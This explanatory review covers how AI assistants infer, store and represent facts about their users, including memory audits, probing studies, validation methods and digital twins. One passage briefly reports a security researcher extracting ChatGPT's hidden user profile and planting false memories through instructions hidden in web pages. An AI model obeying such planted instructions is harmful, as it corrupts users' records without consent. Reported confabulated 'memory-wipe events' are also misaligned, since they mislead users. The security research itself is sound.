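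A model can misjudge a participant because it didn't find the relevant messages, because it misread them, or because no message contained the answer. Better models would reduce each kind of error by a different amount.

Accuracy depended heavily on finding the right messages. Changing only the search phrases raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.38 for communication about mental health and from 0.12 to 0.31 for discrimination. When the models instead read the whole month of messages in batches, the correlations for the three most successful questionnaires were only 0.11 to 0.17, well below those from a few well-chosen excerpts.

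Better models could remove most of these failures by writing better search phrases and keeping track of more text at once. But for the other five questionnaires, the probes left the correlations near zero or made them worse, so finding more relevant messages was apparently not enough.

Many errors came from mistaking who a message was about. For example, a more accurate explanation left out an insult aimed at somebody else. In a less accurate one, a model combined a participant's replies to friends in distress with several mentions of suicidal thoughts and predicted a score of 3.5 out of 4 for communication about mental health, though the participant had reported 0.

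However, that participant's answer is puzzling because the questionnaire also covers conversations about friends' difficulties. If the model was right that such conversations took place, a low score would have been more accurate than 0. Some apparent model errors may arise because participants forgot something or were reluctant to report it.

Models also draw wrong conclusions from what people leave out of their messages. One model found no signs that a participant's social media use made them anxious or kept them from other activities, so it predicted a score of 0 for problematic use. The participant had reported 3.33 out of 4. Few teenagers would mention these problems to a friend, so not finding them in the messages is weak evidence that a teenager doesn't have them.

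Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, since tracking speakers and judging what silence means are reasoning skills. The ten models in the study were small enough to run on the researchers' own secure computers, and stronger models exist. The stereotypes that Zaman and Garimella found may be harder to remove, because a model that reasons carefully from a wrong assumption will still reach the wrong conclusion.

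If an adolescent never tells anyone that a friend's comforting message felt hollow, no reader of the messages can know it. Two people can have almost the same conversations and feel very differently about them. A better model can learn how people usually feel after such conversations and guess the most likely feeling, but it can't tell which of the two people's messages it is reading.

A better model could recognise that it doesn't know. The model that predicted 3.8 for support lacked the evidence it needed and answered as if it had it. Only the second error is a failure of reasoning. Università Cattolica's *AI & Human Resources* describes a similar weakness in ChatGPT 4, which had some ability to infer personality from texts but limited ability to recognise whether a text was suitable or representative enough to judge.

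The scoring in the study by Ding and colleagues did little to discourage guessing. A model could decline to answer if the evidence was insufficient, but the researchers ran each prediction five times and took the median of the valid answers, which excluded refusals. A model that declined four times and guessed once would be scored on that guess.

It is also hard to tell how many of the failures each cause explains. To protect the participants and their friends, the researchers never read the messages, so nobody could check whether an attentive human reader would have noticed what the models missed. If a stronger model made much better predictions about support from the same messages, the evidence must have been there. A failure to improve would be inconclusive, because the evidence might be absent or the stronger model might be misreading it too.

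If a person's message history contains no evidence of a trait or experience, more messages help only if the person eventually mentions it. A different kind of record may help more. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. YouTube searches were best for inferring religion, Google searches for income, and ChatGPT conversations for age, education and voting preference.

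If a feeling leaves no trace anywhere, someone has to ask the person about it. Ding and colleagues suggest that a system could point to the messages in which friends offered help and ask the participant how those exchanges felt. A long history would help the system choose what to ask about.

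## What deployed assistants store and represent about their users

Deployed assistants already summarize users' message histories into notes about them and use those notes in later conversations. Researchers can read many of these notes because the companies let users see or export them. The notes may contain less than the underlying model infers about someone during a conversation.

### What ChatGPT writes down

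*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the memory entries in data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, who had used the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, to request copies of the data held about them. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 entries about 65 of them. A typical entry is a single sentence, such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation."

The exported files record each use of ChatGPT's memory tool, so the researchers could trace every entry to the message that triggered it. They searched those messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases (4%). ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without being asked, though the search may have missed requests worded differently. But in a larger audit, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 entries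 from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere, and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. Garimella calls this analysis a first pass.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the content of their entries, and it found psychological information in 52%. The researchers' own labels for a sample agreed with GPT-4o's 93% of the time. The table converts their results into shares of all 2,050 entries. An entry can belong to more than one category.

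| Type of content | Share of psychological entries | Approximate share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Desires, including preferences and goals | 73% | 38% |
| Intentions | 16% | 8% |
| Emotions | 14% | 7% |
| Beliefs | 11% | 6% |

Much of the content counted in the 52% is less intrusive than the figure sounds, since even a preference for short answers fits the definition of a desire. But some entries are about private feelings. One describes a fear of failure, particularly over big career decisions, and another describes a user who has sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

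### From a request to a fact

Dash and colleagues checked how faithful the entries were by comparing them with what users had written. They report that 84% of entries are directly grounded in users' words. The figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the comparison text, so it doesn't mean that 84% of entries are accurate.

The comparison text also made overlap more likely, because it included the user's past conversations and the entries ChatGPT had saved earlier. An earlier entry could support a later one, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given word by coincidence. When the researchers compared each entry with only the message that had triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

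A second check looked at meaning. GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it:

- 77% of entries repeated, paraphrased or summarised something the user had written.
- 14% followed logically from it.
- 5% had weak support.
- 4% had no support or contradicted it. Some of these may be correct, because ChatGPT had sometimes read an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't see.

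In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana". Most people who ask this probably do like Nirvana, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. GPT-4o labelled the inference as weakly supported during the study, although Infobae's *ChatGPT crea el 96% de los perfiles psicológicos que guarda* (2026) attributes the label to ChatGPT itself. The saved entry had no qualification, so it read like something the user had stated.

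The more guesses about a user a reply relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If three entries are each 85% likely to be true, and independent, the chance that all three are true is 61%. A reply that relies on all three will be based on at least one mistake about four times in ten, even though each guess was sensible.

Entries can also include details the user never supplied. In another case, a user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT saved an entry describing this person as now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand.

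Dash and colleagues didn't ask the participants whether the entries were true. An entry can match a conversation and still be wrong about the person, who may have been joking, exaggerating or asking on someone else's behalf. The 77% therefore measures how well ChatGPT's entries match the conversations, and their accuracy about the users could be higher or lower.

### How entries change

The entries in the study come from ChatGPT's original memory feature, which OpenAI launched in 2024. It writes individual notes during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the newer system, which goes through many past conversations in the background and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the result is a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

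According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude instead saves separate topics as the conversation goes along. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next conversation.

| | When it writes | How it revises | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's original saved memories | During a conversation | Updates or deletes individual notes | Individual notes |
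| ChatGPT's newer memory | In the background, across conversations | Rewrites a broader summary | The summary, by correcting or deleting information |
| Claude's current memory | During a conversation | Adds to or changes topics | Each topic |

OpenAI gives the example of a user's trip to Singapore. Before the trip, the system stores the memory that the user is going there in July. Afterwards, it changes the memory to the past tense, so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants in Singapore once the user is back in California.

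This kind of revision works well for events with a date, but a mood has no scheduled end, so the system can't use the date to determine when "User has been feeling lonely" stopped being true. Unless the user mentions the subject again, a passing state of mind can remain in the record as if it were a lasting trait.

OpenAI tests its memory systems on whether replies use remembered information correctly. The Decoder reports scores of 82.8% for recalling facts, up from 41.5% for the 2024 system, and 71.3% for following preferences, up from 31.4%. The score for taking account of the passage of time rose to 75.1%, from 52.2% a year earlier. A system could get full marks on these tests by remembering that a user is vegetarian and suggesting suitable meals, without working out why the user stopped eating meat.

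### Confidence and alternative explanations

The help pages for ChatGPT's and Claude's memory describe how to correct entries, but mention neither confidence levels nor competing explanations of the same behaviour. The systems may use such information without showing it, and in 2025 at least one of them attached something that looked like a confidence level.

Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a user profile that ChatGPT hid from users at the time. Rehberger got the model to print it by asking about its hidden instructions. Many entries ended with "Confidence=high", including one that he was based in Seattle and another that he preferred structured formatting. He had never seen any other confidence value in the main profile he examined.

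The model can't use a label that never varies to decide which entries to doubt. Rehberger looked at only two accounts, so other users may have had entries marked "low". He also warns that the model may have made up parts of what it printed. In one case, it listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened.

An assistant that infers a person's interests from their data needs to consider alternative explanations. Google's Personal Intelligence lets its assistant, Gemini, use information from a person's other Google services, such as email and photos. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google warns that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and assume they love golf, when they are there because they love their son, who plays.

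Photos that show who is holding the club could distinguish between the two explanations, and so could asking the user, but more photos of the same kind can't. A system would have a reason to look for this evidence only if it had kept both explanations rather than saving "loves golf".

If Gemini wrongly infers that a user likes golf, Google's remedy is for the user to tell it "I don't like golf". This removes the wrong conclusion without supplying the right one, and it only works if the user notices the error. Someone who gets a golf-themed holiday suggestion may just ignore it. Google has also described a related fault called "tunnel vision", which MediaPost reports means relying too heavily on a personal inference where it isn't appropriate, such as letting a user's love of coffee shops shape the plan for a trip to Australia.

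### Inferring age and distress

Some systems infer users' characteristics for safety rather than personalisation. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18. The signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, how its use changes over time, and the age the user has stated. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the settings for under-18s, and an adult can restore the normal settings by verifying their age.

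OpenAI's announcement didn't include an error rate. The Llama model that Zaman and Garimella tested on ChatGPT histories put only 52% of users in the right age bracket, but it chose among several brackets using only text. Deciding whether someone is an adult is a different task, and account activity may improve accuracy.

Defaulting to under-18 settings treats fewer teenagers as adults but wrongly restricts more adults. A single accuracy figure would hide that trade-off, so a useful report would give the two error rates separately.

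Distress is harder to detect reliably because serious cases are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These hypothetical rates are probably optimistic. Among a million users, the detector would correctly flag 1,485 of the 1,500 people at risk but also flag 9,985 others, so only about 13% of the people it flagged would be at risk.

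A low figure like this can be acceptable if the response is gentle, such as asking how the person is or giving a helpline number. Calling the police would be much harder to justify. The detector also relies only on what people write, so the 0.15% doesn't include anyone who hides their distress.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that even when a user has turned off memory or personalisation, context is still used in limited ways for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

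### What a model represents internally

A model may also form a picture of the user that it never writes down. As a language model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to facts about the person. Researchers look for these patterns with a probe, a simple program trained to predict a fact from the activations. A common type calculates

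score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from examples, and b is a constant. If the probe is looking for signs that a user is older, a high score means that the activations resemble those from conversations with older users.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes that could read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. They then built a dashboard that displayed these estimates beside the conversation and let users change them.

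A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information it detects. A user's spelling may leave a trace of their education in the activations even if that trace has no effect on the reply. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and check whether the reply changes. Adding a multiple of the probe's weights, α × w, to the activations raises the probe's score by α × ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If raising an age probe's score makes the model reply as it would to an older user, the pattern affects its behaviour.

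When Chen and colleagues changed the model's representation of the user, its answers to the same question changed to suit the new description. A model's answers can therefore differ between two people because of the age or income it has inferred for them, even if the answers never mention that inference.

These results don't show that the guesses are accurate for real people. As in *Mind2Dialogue*, language models played the users in the training conversations, so the probes may partly have learned patterns specific to those models' writing.

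Later work suggests that such guesses can be hard to correct within the conversation. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández gave models conversations containing stereotypical cues about a user's demographic group. For some groups, the models' inference persisted even after the user explicitly identified with a different group. Using a probe to shift the models' activations towards the stated identity reduced the problem, but users of ordinary chat products cannot do this.

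All of these attributes are lasting facts about a person, not states of mind. Research on beliefs has mostly used characters in stories. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang trained probes on models' activations to read whether a belief was true or false from a character's point of view. When they altered the activations along the directions they had found, how well the models answered questions about beliefs changed substantially.

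*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces the process in more detail, using short stories in which two characters each put something in a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. To answer what Bob believes is in the bottle, a Llama 3 model does roughly the following:

1. As it reads, it gives each character, object and drink an internal marker for its order in the story, such as first character or second drink.
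2. It stores the markers for Bob and the bottle together with the marker for the beer.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it uses their markers to find the marker for the matching drink.
4. It follows that marker back to the word "beer" and gives it as the answer.

If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another marker linking the two and uses it to include Bob's actions in its account of what Carla believes. The researchers tested each step by copying activations from one story into another and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

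This is good evidence that the model tracks who knows what, at least in these stories, instead of only repeating familiar answers. But the stories state everything the model needs, so it never has to work out from Bob's tone whether he is annoyed. The mechanism shows how a model can keep different people's beliefs separate once it has the relevant facts, which is only part of inferring a real user's state of mind.

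### What users can see and correct

Users can see more of what assistants write down about them than they could in 2025. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town where he lives, because he had mentioned it in earlier chats. He then had to use a special prompt to find out what ChatGPT’s profile of him contained.

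ChatGPT now has a summary page where users can enter corrections, and it sometimes lists the sources behind a personalised reply. OpenAI notes that the summary can leave things out and that the sources may not show everything that influenced a reply.

Deleting information can take several steps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved memory fully, a user must delete both the memory and the chat it came from, then check the summary, files and connected apps. In Claude's current system, entries also remain after the user deletes the conversation that produced them, but the user can delete each entry separately. Anthropic's older system removed deleted conversations from its summary.

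The companies also limit what their assistants save. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* states that Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns this on. Claude never stores a few things, including criminal history and immigration status. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks.

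That training has not been fully effective. In the study by Dash and colleagues, 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories. GPT-4o's labels for sensitive data were less reliable than its labels for psychological content, and matched the researchers' labels only 74% of the time. But Garimella also found medical entries, including one that listed six drugs, most of them with doses.

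Garimella estimates that about 65% of entries contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works. The greater risk comes from combining entries, because a city, an employer and a spouse's name may each be harmless but can together identify someone. Memories can also expose people who have never used the assistant. Of the 766 users, 205 had entries that identified somebody else, such as a child, a colleague or a former partner.

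Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a message before the user sends it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, the researchers judged that about nine in ten rewritten versions still got a useful answer. The rewriting also removes the sign that the person is struggling, which a good listener would notice.

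Rehberger found that outsiders could make ChatGPT save a memory without the user's consent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page. A false memory planted this way could influence many later conversations.

The assistant could also use an accurate record against the user's interests. Garimella points out that a list of someone's worries, plans and purchases would be valuable to advertisers. According to Infobae, Dash told Gizmodo that an assistant that keeps validating a user's beliefs could reinforce prejudice or political extremism. Neither audit found evidence of this, because both examined what ChatGPT stored, not how it affected people. To test this directly, Garimella proposes giving an assistant different invented memories, asking it the same questions, and measuring how its answers change.

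## How an inferred state of mind could be validated, and how accurate it could be

An entry in ChatGPT's memory can match everything a user has typed and still be wrong about the user. To check an inference about someone's state of mind, a researcher needs evidence beyond the text it was based on. They can ask the person, compare the inference with other observers' judgements, run the model again, wait to see what the person does next, or change something and watch the response. A wrong inference can pass any one of these checks, but it is less likely to pass all of them.

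### What people know about themselves

Researchers usually take the person's own report as the right answer. How far that is justified depends on what the report is about.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

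Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they name causes that sound plausible. Observers who only hear about the situation tend to name the same ones. A language model is trained on many such explanations. If it infers that a user picked a product for its quality and the user agrees, both may be repeating the same common-sense theory.

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such experiments set people an impossible task, because each shopper saw only one arrangement and could not know that a different order would have changed the result. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know a lot about what they are currently feeling, attending to and planning. If a user says "I'm annoyed because you changed the file", the reported annoyance is therefore better evidence than the explanation for it.

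Agreement is even weaker evidence when the user sees the inference before responding to it. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, and later gave each a sketch that they believed was individual and based on their answers. Every student got the same text, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book. One statement was that the reader sometimes has serious doubts about whether they made the right decision. The students rated the sketch's accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average.

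A user who reads an assistant's summary of their personality and thinks "that's me" may be making the same mistake. A better test is to show each user five summaries, with names, jobs and other identifying facts removed, and ask which one is theirs. If the summaries are as vague as Forer's, about 20 users in 100 will pick their own by chance. If 40 do, the summaries contain something specific to the person.

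Some states of mind may depend partly on what the person thinks they are, though Nisbett, Wilson and Forer all treat the two as separate. The philosopher Charles Taylor called people "self-interpreting animals" and argued that how we understand our feelings is part of what those feelings are. Suppose a woman feels uneasy around a colleague and takes it for dislike, then later decides it is envy. Her new description may change the feeling itself, so that she feels ashamed where she used to feel superior and wants to catch up with the colleague instead of avoiding him.

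If Taylor is right, a sincere report of such a state partly makes itself true, and no outside measurement could simply overrule it. Feeling supported by friends is probably a state of this kind, which is why Ding and colleagues could not infer it from the friendly messages in "Seeing Is Not Knowing". But people can still be wrong about themselves. The position of the stockings can affect a shopper's choice whether or not the shopper believes it did, and someone who shouts that they aren't angry can be mistaken.

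Taylor's view also complicates validation. If an assistant tells a user "you seem resentful", the user may come to see a vague irritation as resentment and agree. The inference is then correct, but it wasn't when the assistant made it. Researchers should therefore collect the user's own description before revealing the inference.

### Other observers and repeated runs

When several observers independently give the same answer, they are probably responding to something in the evidence, but they may all be wrong about the person. In a 2024 study by Xubo Cao and Michal Kosinski, GPT-4's personality ratings of 226 public figures correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 with the public's average ratings. This shows that GPT-4 can reproduce these people's reputations, which may be inaccurate. For example, a politician whom everyone considers warm may be cold in private.

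An even more basic requirement is that a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question about the same text. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska tested this in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (May 2026), using 15 anonymised calls to a Polish-language call centre, divided into 552 segments. Three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) received the recordings and accurate transcripts. Each model scored them four times under identical conditions, on up to 213 measures of qualities such as emotion, engagement, intention and style.

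The researchers then calculated each measure's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects differences between segments and not differences between runs. For a single run, the formula is

reliability = (B − W) ÷ (B + (k − 1) × W)

where k is the number of runs, B is the variation between segments, and W is the variation between runs of the same segment (both as mean squares, the standard quantities in an analysis of variance). If B is 17 and W is 1 with four runs, the reliability is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. For the average of the four runs, the formula is (B − W) ÷ B, which gives 0.94, because random differences between runs partly cancel out.

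| Measures with a reliability of at least 0.9, out of 213 | Single run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 88 | 159 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 126 | 156 |
| All three models | 31 | 89 |

Only 31 measures (15%) reached 0.9 in all three models on a single run, and a live assistant usually has time for only one run. Even that count overstates the result, because at least 17 of the 31 just record the length of what someone said or count turns or questions, which ordinary software can do.

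The models were fairly consistent about how positive or negative a segment was, with reliabilities of 0.88 to 0.93. They were very inconsistent about the shift in emotional arousal, with reliabilities of −0.05 to 0.17. Low reliability is to be expected for a measure of change, because it combines the errors of two ratings and the real change is often small. This is a problem because an assistant would want to notice a sudden shift in the user's mood. These are older models, and 15 calls are a small sample, so current models may well do better.

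High reliability doesn't make a measure accurate. A model that mistakes politeness for satisfaction would be highly reliable if it rated a furious but polite caller's satisfaction 8 out of 10 on every run. A developer can make almost any model more repeatable by reducing the randomness in how it picks words, without teaching it anything about callers.

Krzemińska and colleagues compared the scores that three models gave on the 31 most repeatable measures. All three pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on only 9 measures, and all three pairs fell into the worst category of disagreement on 5. On those 5, each model kept giving nearly the same scores, but no two models gave similar ones, so at least two of the three must have been consistently wrong. The researchers didn't test whether any model was right, because they doubt that human judgements are stable enough to serve as a reference.

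### Later behaviour and experiments

Predicting what someone will do avoids the problems of self-report, and a prediction made in advance can't be adjusted to fit the result. But a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses would have led to a different prediction. For example, the annoyed ThoughtTrace user who went on to ask for a diet plan did what a satisfied user would have done.

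Changing the situation gives stronger evidence, particularly about causes. Suppose an assistant's theory is that a user stops replying because its answers are too long. It can test this by choosing at random whether to make each answer long or short. If the user stops replying after 40% of long answers and 10% of short ones, and there are enough answers to rule out chance, length affects whether this user replies. The user's own report couldn't establish this as firmly, because the user sees only one version of each answer.

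The experiment doesn't show why length matters. Testing each possible explanation requires another experiment, and no experiment can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation.

### Guesses that make themselves true

An assistant usually acts on its guesses, and its actions can produce the behaviour it predicted. In a 1977 experiment by Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid, men spoke on the phone with women they had never met. Each man first saw a photograph that was supposedly of his partner but actually showed another woman, and whether he got an attractive or unattractive one was random. Judges who heard only the women's side of the calls rated the women as friendlier and more sociable when the man had seen an attractive photograph. These men had expected their partners to be warm and treated them warmly, and the women had responded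 the same way.

The same thing could easily happen in a chat. Suppose an assistant guesses that a user likes brief exchanges and gives short answers. With less to respond to, the user writes short messages too. The assistant assumes that people who like brevity write short messages 80% of the time and other people 40% of the time, so it treats every short message as 2-to-1 evidence for its guess and every long one as 3-to-1 evidence against it. But suppose anyone who gets short answers writes short messages 80% of the time. After four short messages and one long one, the assistant's odds that its guess is right have risen by a factor of 2⁴ ÷ 3, or about 5, although the messages contain no information about what the user likes.

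Acting on a correct hypothesis can also make it look false. If an assistant correctly infers that a user is about to give up and offers help that keeps them going, the predicted outcome does not occur.

One remedy is to keep the prediction away from the part of the system that writes the answers. Another is to occasionally act against the prediction, for instance by giving a full-length answer to one request in five, chosen at random. If the user's messages get longer after those answers, the assistant was at least partly causing their brevity. Telling users about the inference is less helpful, because earlier research cited by Krzemińska and colleagues suggests that people change how they write when they know a system is analysing them.

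### The reliability ceiling

Even a perfect understanding of a person would not produce a perfect score, because the reference answers contain noise. Someone who rates their anxiety at 6 might have said 5 or 7 a minute later. This noise limits how high a correlation can be, and a short derivation gives the limit.

Suppose a model's guesses, x, and people's reports, y, each consist of a stable part and random noise:

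x = t + e and y = u + f

Here t and u are the stable parts, and e and f are the noise. The reliability of the guesses, Rₓ, is the variance of t divided by the variance of x, and the reliability of the reports, Rᵧ, is the variance of u divided by the variance of y. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, only the stable parts move together, so the covariance of x and y equals the covariance of t and u. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of x and y gives the observed correlation:

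observed correlation = (correlation of t and u) × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

The correlation of t and u can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed √(Rₓ × Rᵧ). With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the limit is √0.72, or about 0.85. A model with an observed correlation of 0.60 has then reached about 71% of the limit (0.60 ÷ 0.85).

A model that always gives the same answer to the same text has a reliability of 1. If people's reports have a reliability of 0.8, the model's answers can correlate with them at up to √0.8, or about 0.89. People's own reports on two occasions would correlate at only 0.8, because both sets contain noise. So in principle, a model could predict people's next reports better than their previous reports do.

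Researchers often estimate reliability by asking the same question again after two weeks. That works for traits, but someone who was anxious on the 1st and calm on the 15th can give different answers that are both accurate. Treating the change as noise would set the ceiling on accuracy too low and make the model's performance look too good. To estimate reliability for a passing state, researchers need to ask several questions about the same moment.

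In the diary study by Ringwald and colleagues, models' ratings correlated at 0.28 with how far people were from their usual selves on a given day. If the people's daily reports had a reliability of 0.6 and the models' ratings 0.7 (invented but plausible figures), noise would limit the correlation to 0.65. The observed 0.28 is less than half of that, so noise would explain only part of the models' poor result.

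The formula also fails if the errors in the model's guess and the self-report are related. Someone who wants to appear calm may hide their anxiety both in the chat and on the questionnaire. The guess and the self-report then agree because they share an error, and their correlation can exceed the formula's ceiling.

Noise isn't the only limit. Even if every user reported their mood perfectly, the text might not contain enough information to infer it.

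### Simulated people and their own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, scored a model against how consistently people repeated their own responses. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, completed a personality questionnaire, and played some economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey questions, the questionnaire and the games.

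A language model was given each participant's interview transcript and answered the same questions as the participant. It matched 68.9% of participants' survey answers, while participants matched 81.3% of their own earlier answers. The ratio of the first number to the second, 0.85, is the study's best-known figure.

Much of that 85% could be reached without the interview. On the same measure, picking answers at random would score about 33%, and a model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%. The interview closed roughly half of the gap between that model and people's own consistency.

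A person's own consistency isn't the true ceiling either, because a model's accuracy can exceed it. Suppose someone is slightly unsure about a yes-or-no question and says yes 90% of the time. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. If every question were like this one, a model with 69% accuracy would be at 77% of the ceiling (69/90), not 84% (69/82).

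Park and colleagues later repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model. Given only the interviews, the model was 69.4% accurate on the survey, hardly higher than before, although they had also removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%. Adding the person's other survey answers to the interview raised it by about 3 points. On this task, a different kind of information seems to have helped more than a better model or a longer interview.

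The new analysis also includes a guess based on the average person, which gives everyone the average score of all participants.

| Average error | Personality traits (scale from 1 to 5) | Economic games (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Average person | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Model with demographics only | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Model with interview | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 0.47 | 0.29 |
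| Person's own answers two weeks apart | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On personality, the model given both kinds of information closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of predicting the average person's answers and the consistency with which participants repeated their own. On the games, it did no better than predicting the average. People may describe themselves as generous in an interview and then keep the money, and the model tended to choose whatever would earn the most.

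The correlations look much better, but they are calculated within each person, so patterns that most people share raise them. With only demographics, the model's personality scores correlated at 0.73 with the participants', even though its average error was no smaller than that of the average-person guess. With both kinds of information, the correlation was 0.86. The participants' own scores correlated at 0.95 across the two weeks, so the ceiling would be √0.95, or 0.97, if the model's answers were perfectly repeatable.

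### Digital twins and the average answer

Other researchers have built "digital twins", models that answer as a particular person, from survey answers instead of interviews. The best-known set, Twin-2K-500, uses more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins predicted new answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. That looks slightly better than Park and colleagues' result.

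Digital twins look much less accurate when judged by how well they capture differences between people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on the same people and got accuracies of 68% to 72%. But the correlations between twins and people on individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would give. The twins also behaved more rationally than people. When the task was to guess a series of random outcomes, every twin always chose the likelier one, which is the best strategy, but only 30% of people did.

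In the study by Peng and colleagues, a model given 14 demographic facts about each person had a closeness score of 0.746. Adding the person's other answers raised the score to only 0.748, but it raised the correlation across people from 0.145 to 0.197. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the same model with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they were supposed to represent (0.252).

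*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates a model's information about people in general from its information about one person. It splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average, which is the only part that distinguishes one person from another. If people rate a policy at 55 out of 100 on average and someone rates it at 70, their deviation is +15.

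In all four datasets examined, the other participants' average answer predicted a person's answer more accurately than the language model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which a model often doesn't have. But it uses no information about the person, so a model's accuracy doesn't demonstrate that it understands the person unless it beats this baseline.

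Ahn and colleagues could also calculate the ceiling on accuracy, because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice. About 61% of the variation in deviations was stable and the rest was noise, so a perfect model could have explained only that 61%, a correlation of 0.78. The twins explained 5.3%, a correlation of 0.23, so most of the variation they missed was stable and could in principle have been predicted.

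A simple statistical model explained 15.4% of the variation using the same records the twins were built from. It had an advantage over the language model because it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, but the result shows that the records contained more information about these people than the language model used.

The twins' predictions did contain some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each twin's predictions to a different participant in the study by Peng and colleagues, the variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. In Twin-2K-500, the predictions captured a fair amount about which policies a person supported, but hardly anything about how that person differed from others on the remaining questions. This may help explain why Park and colleagues got better results, since their interviews covered many of the same social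 issues as the survey.

Park and colleagues checked for the fault that Peng and colleagues had found. Given only a person's demographics, their model matched the person's own answers 61% of the time, and matched the answers of a version given no information about the person 75% of the time. Given interviews and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the version without information 64% of the time. Detailed information about a person can therefore move a model away from its default answers, at least on some topics.

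Training a model on people's answers can make its answers more varied without making it better at capturing how individuals differ. In the Megastudy by Peng and colleagues, training made the digital twins' answers vary almost as much as real people's, but the twins captured less of what was distinctive about each person than they had before training.

A twin may also fail because the model answered the questionnaire badly, even though it understood the person. To check for this, Di Cursi and colleagues gave models a person's true personality scores instead of their Facebook posts. GPT-4 turned the scores into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. When it failed on those traits using the posts, it had therefore more likely misjudged the personality than answered the questionnaire badly.

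### A protocol for one hypothesis about one user

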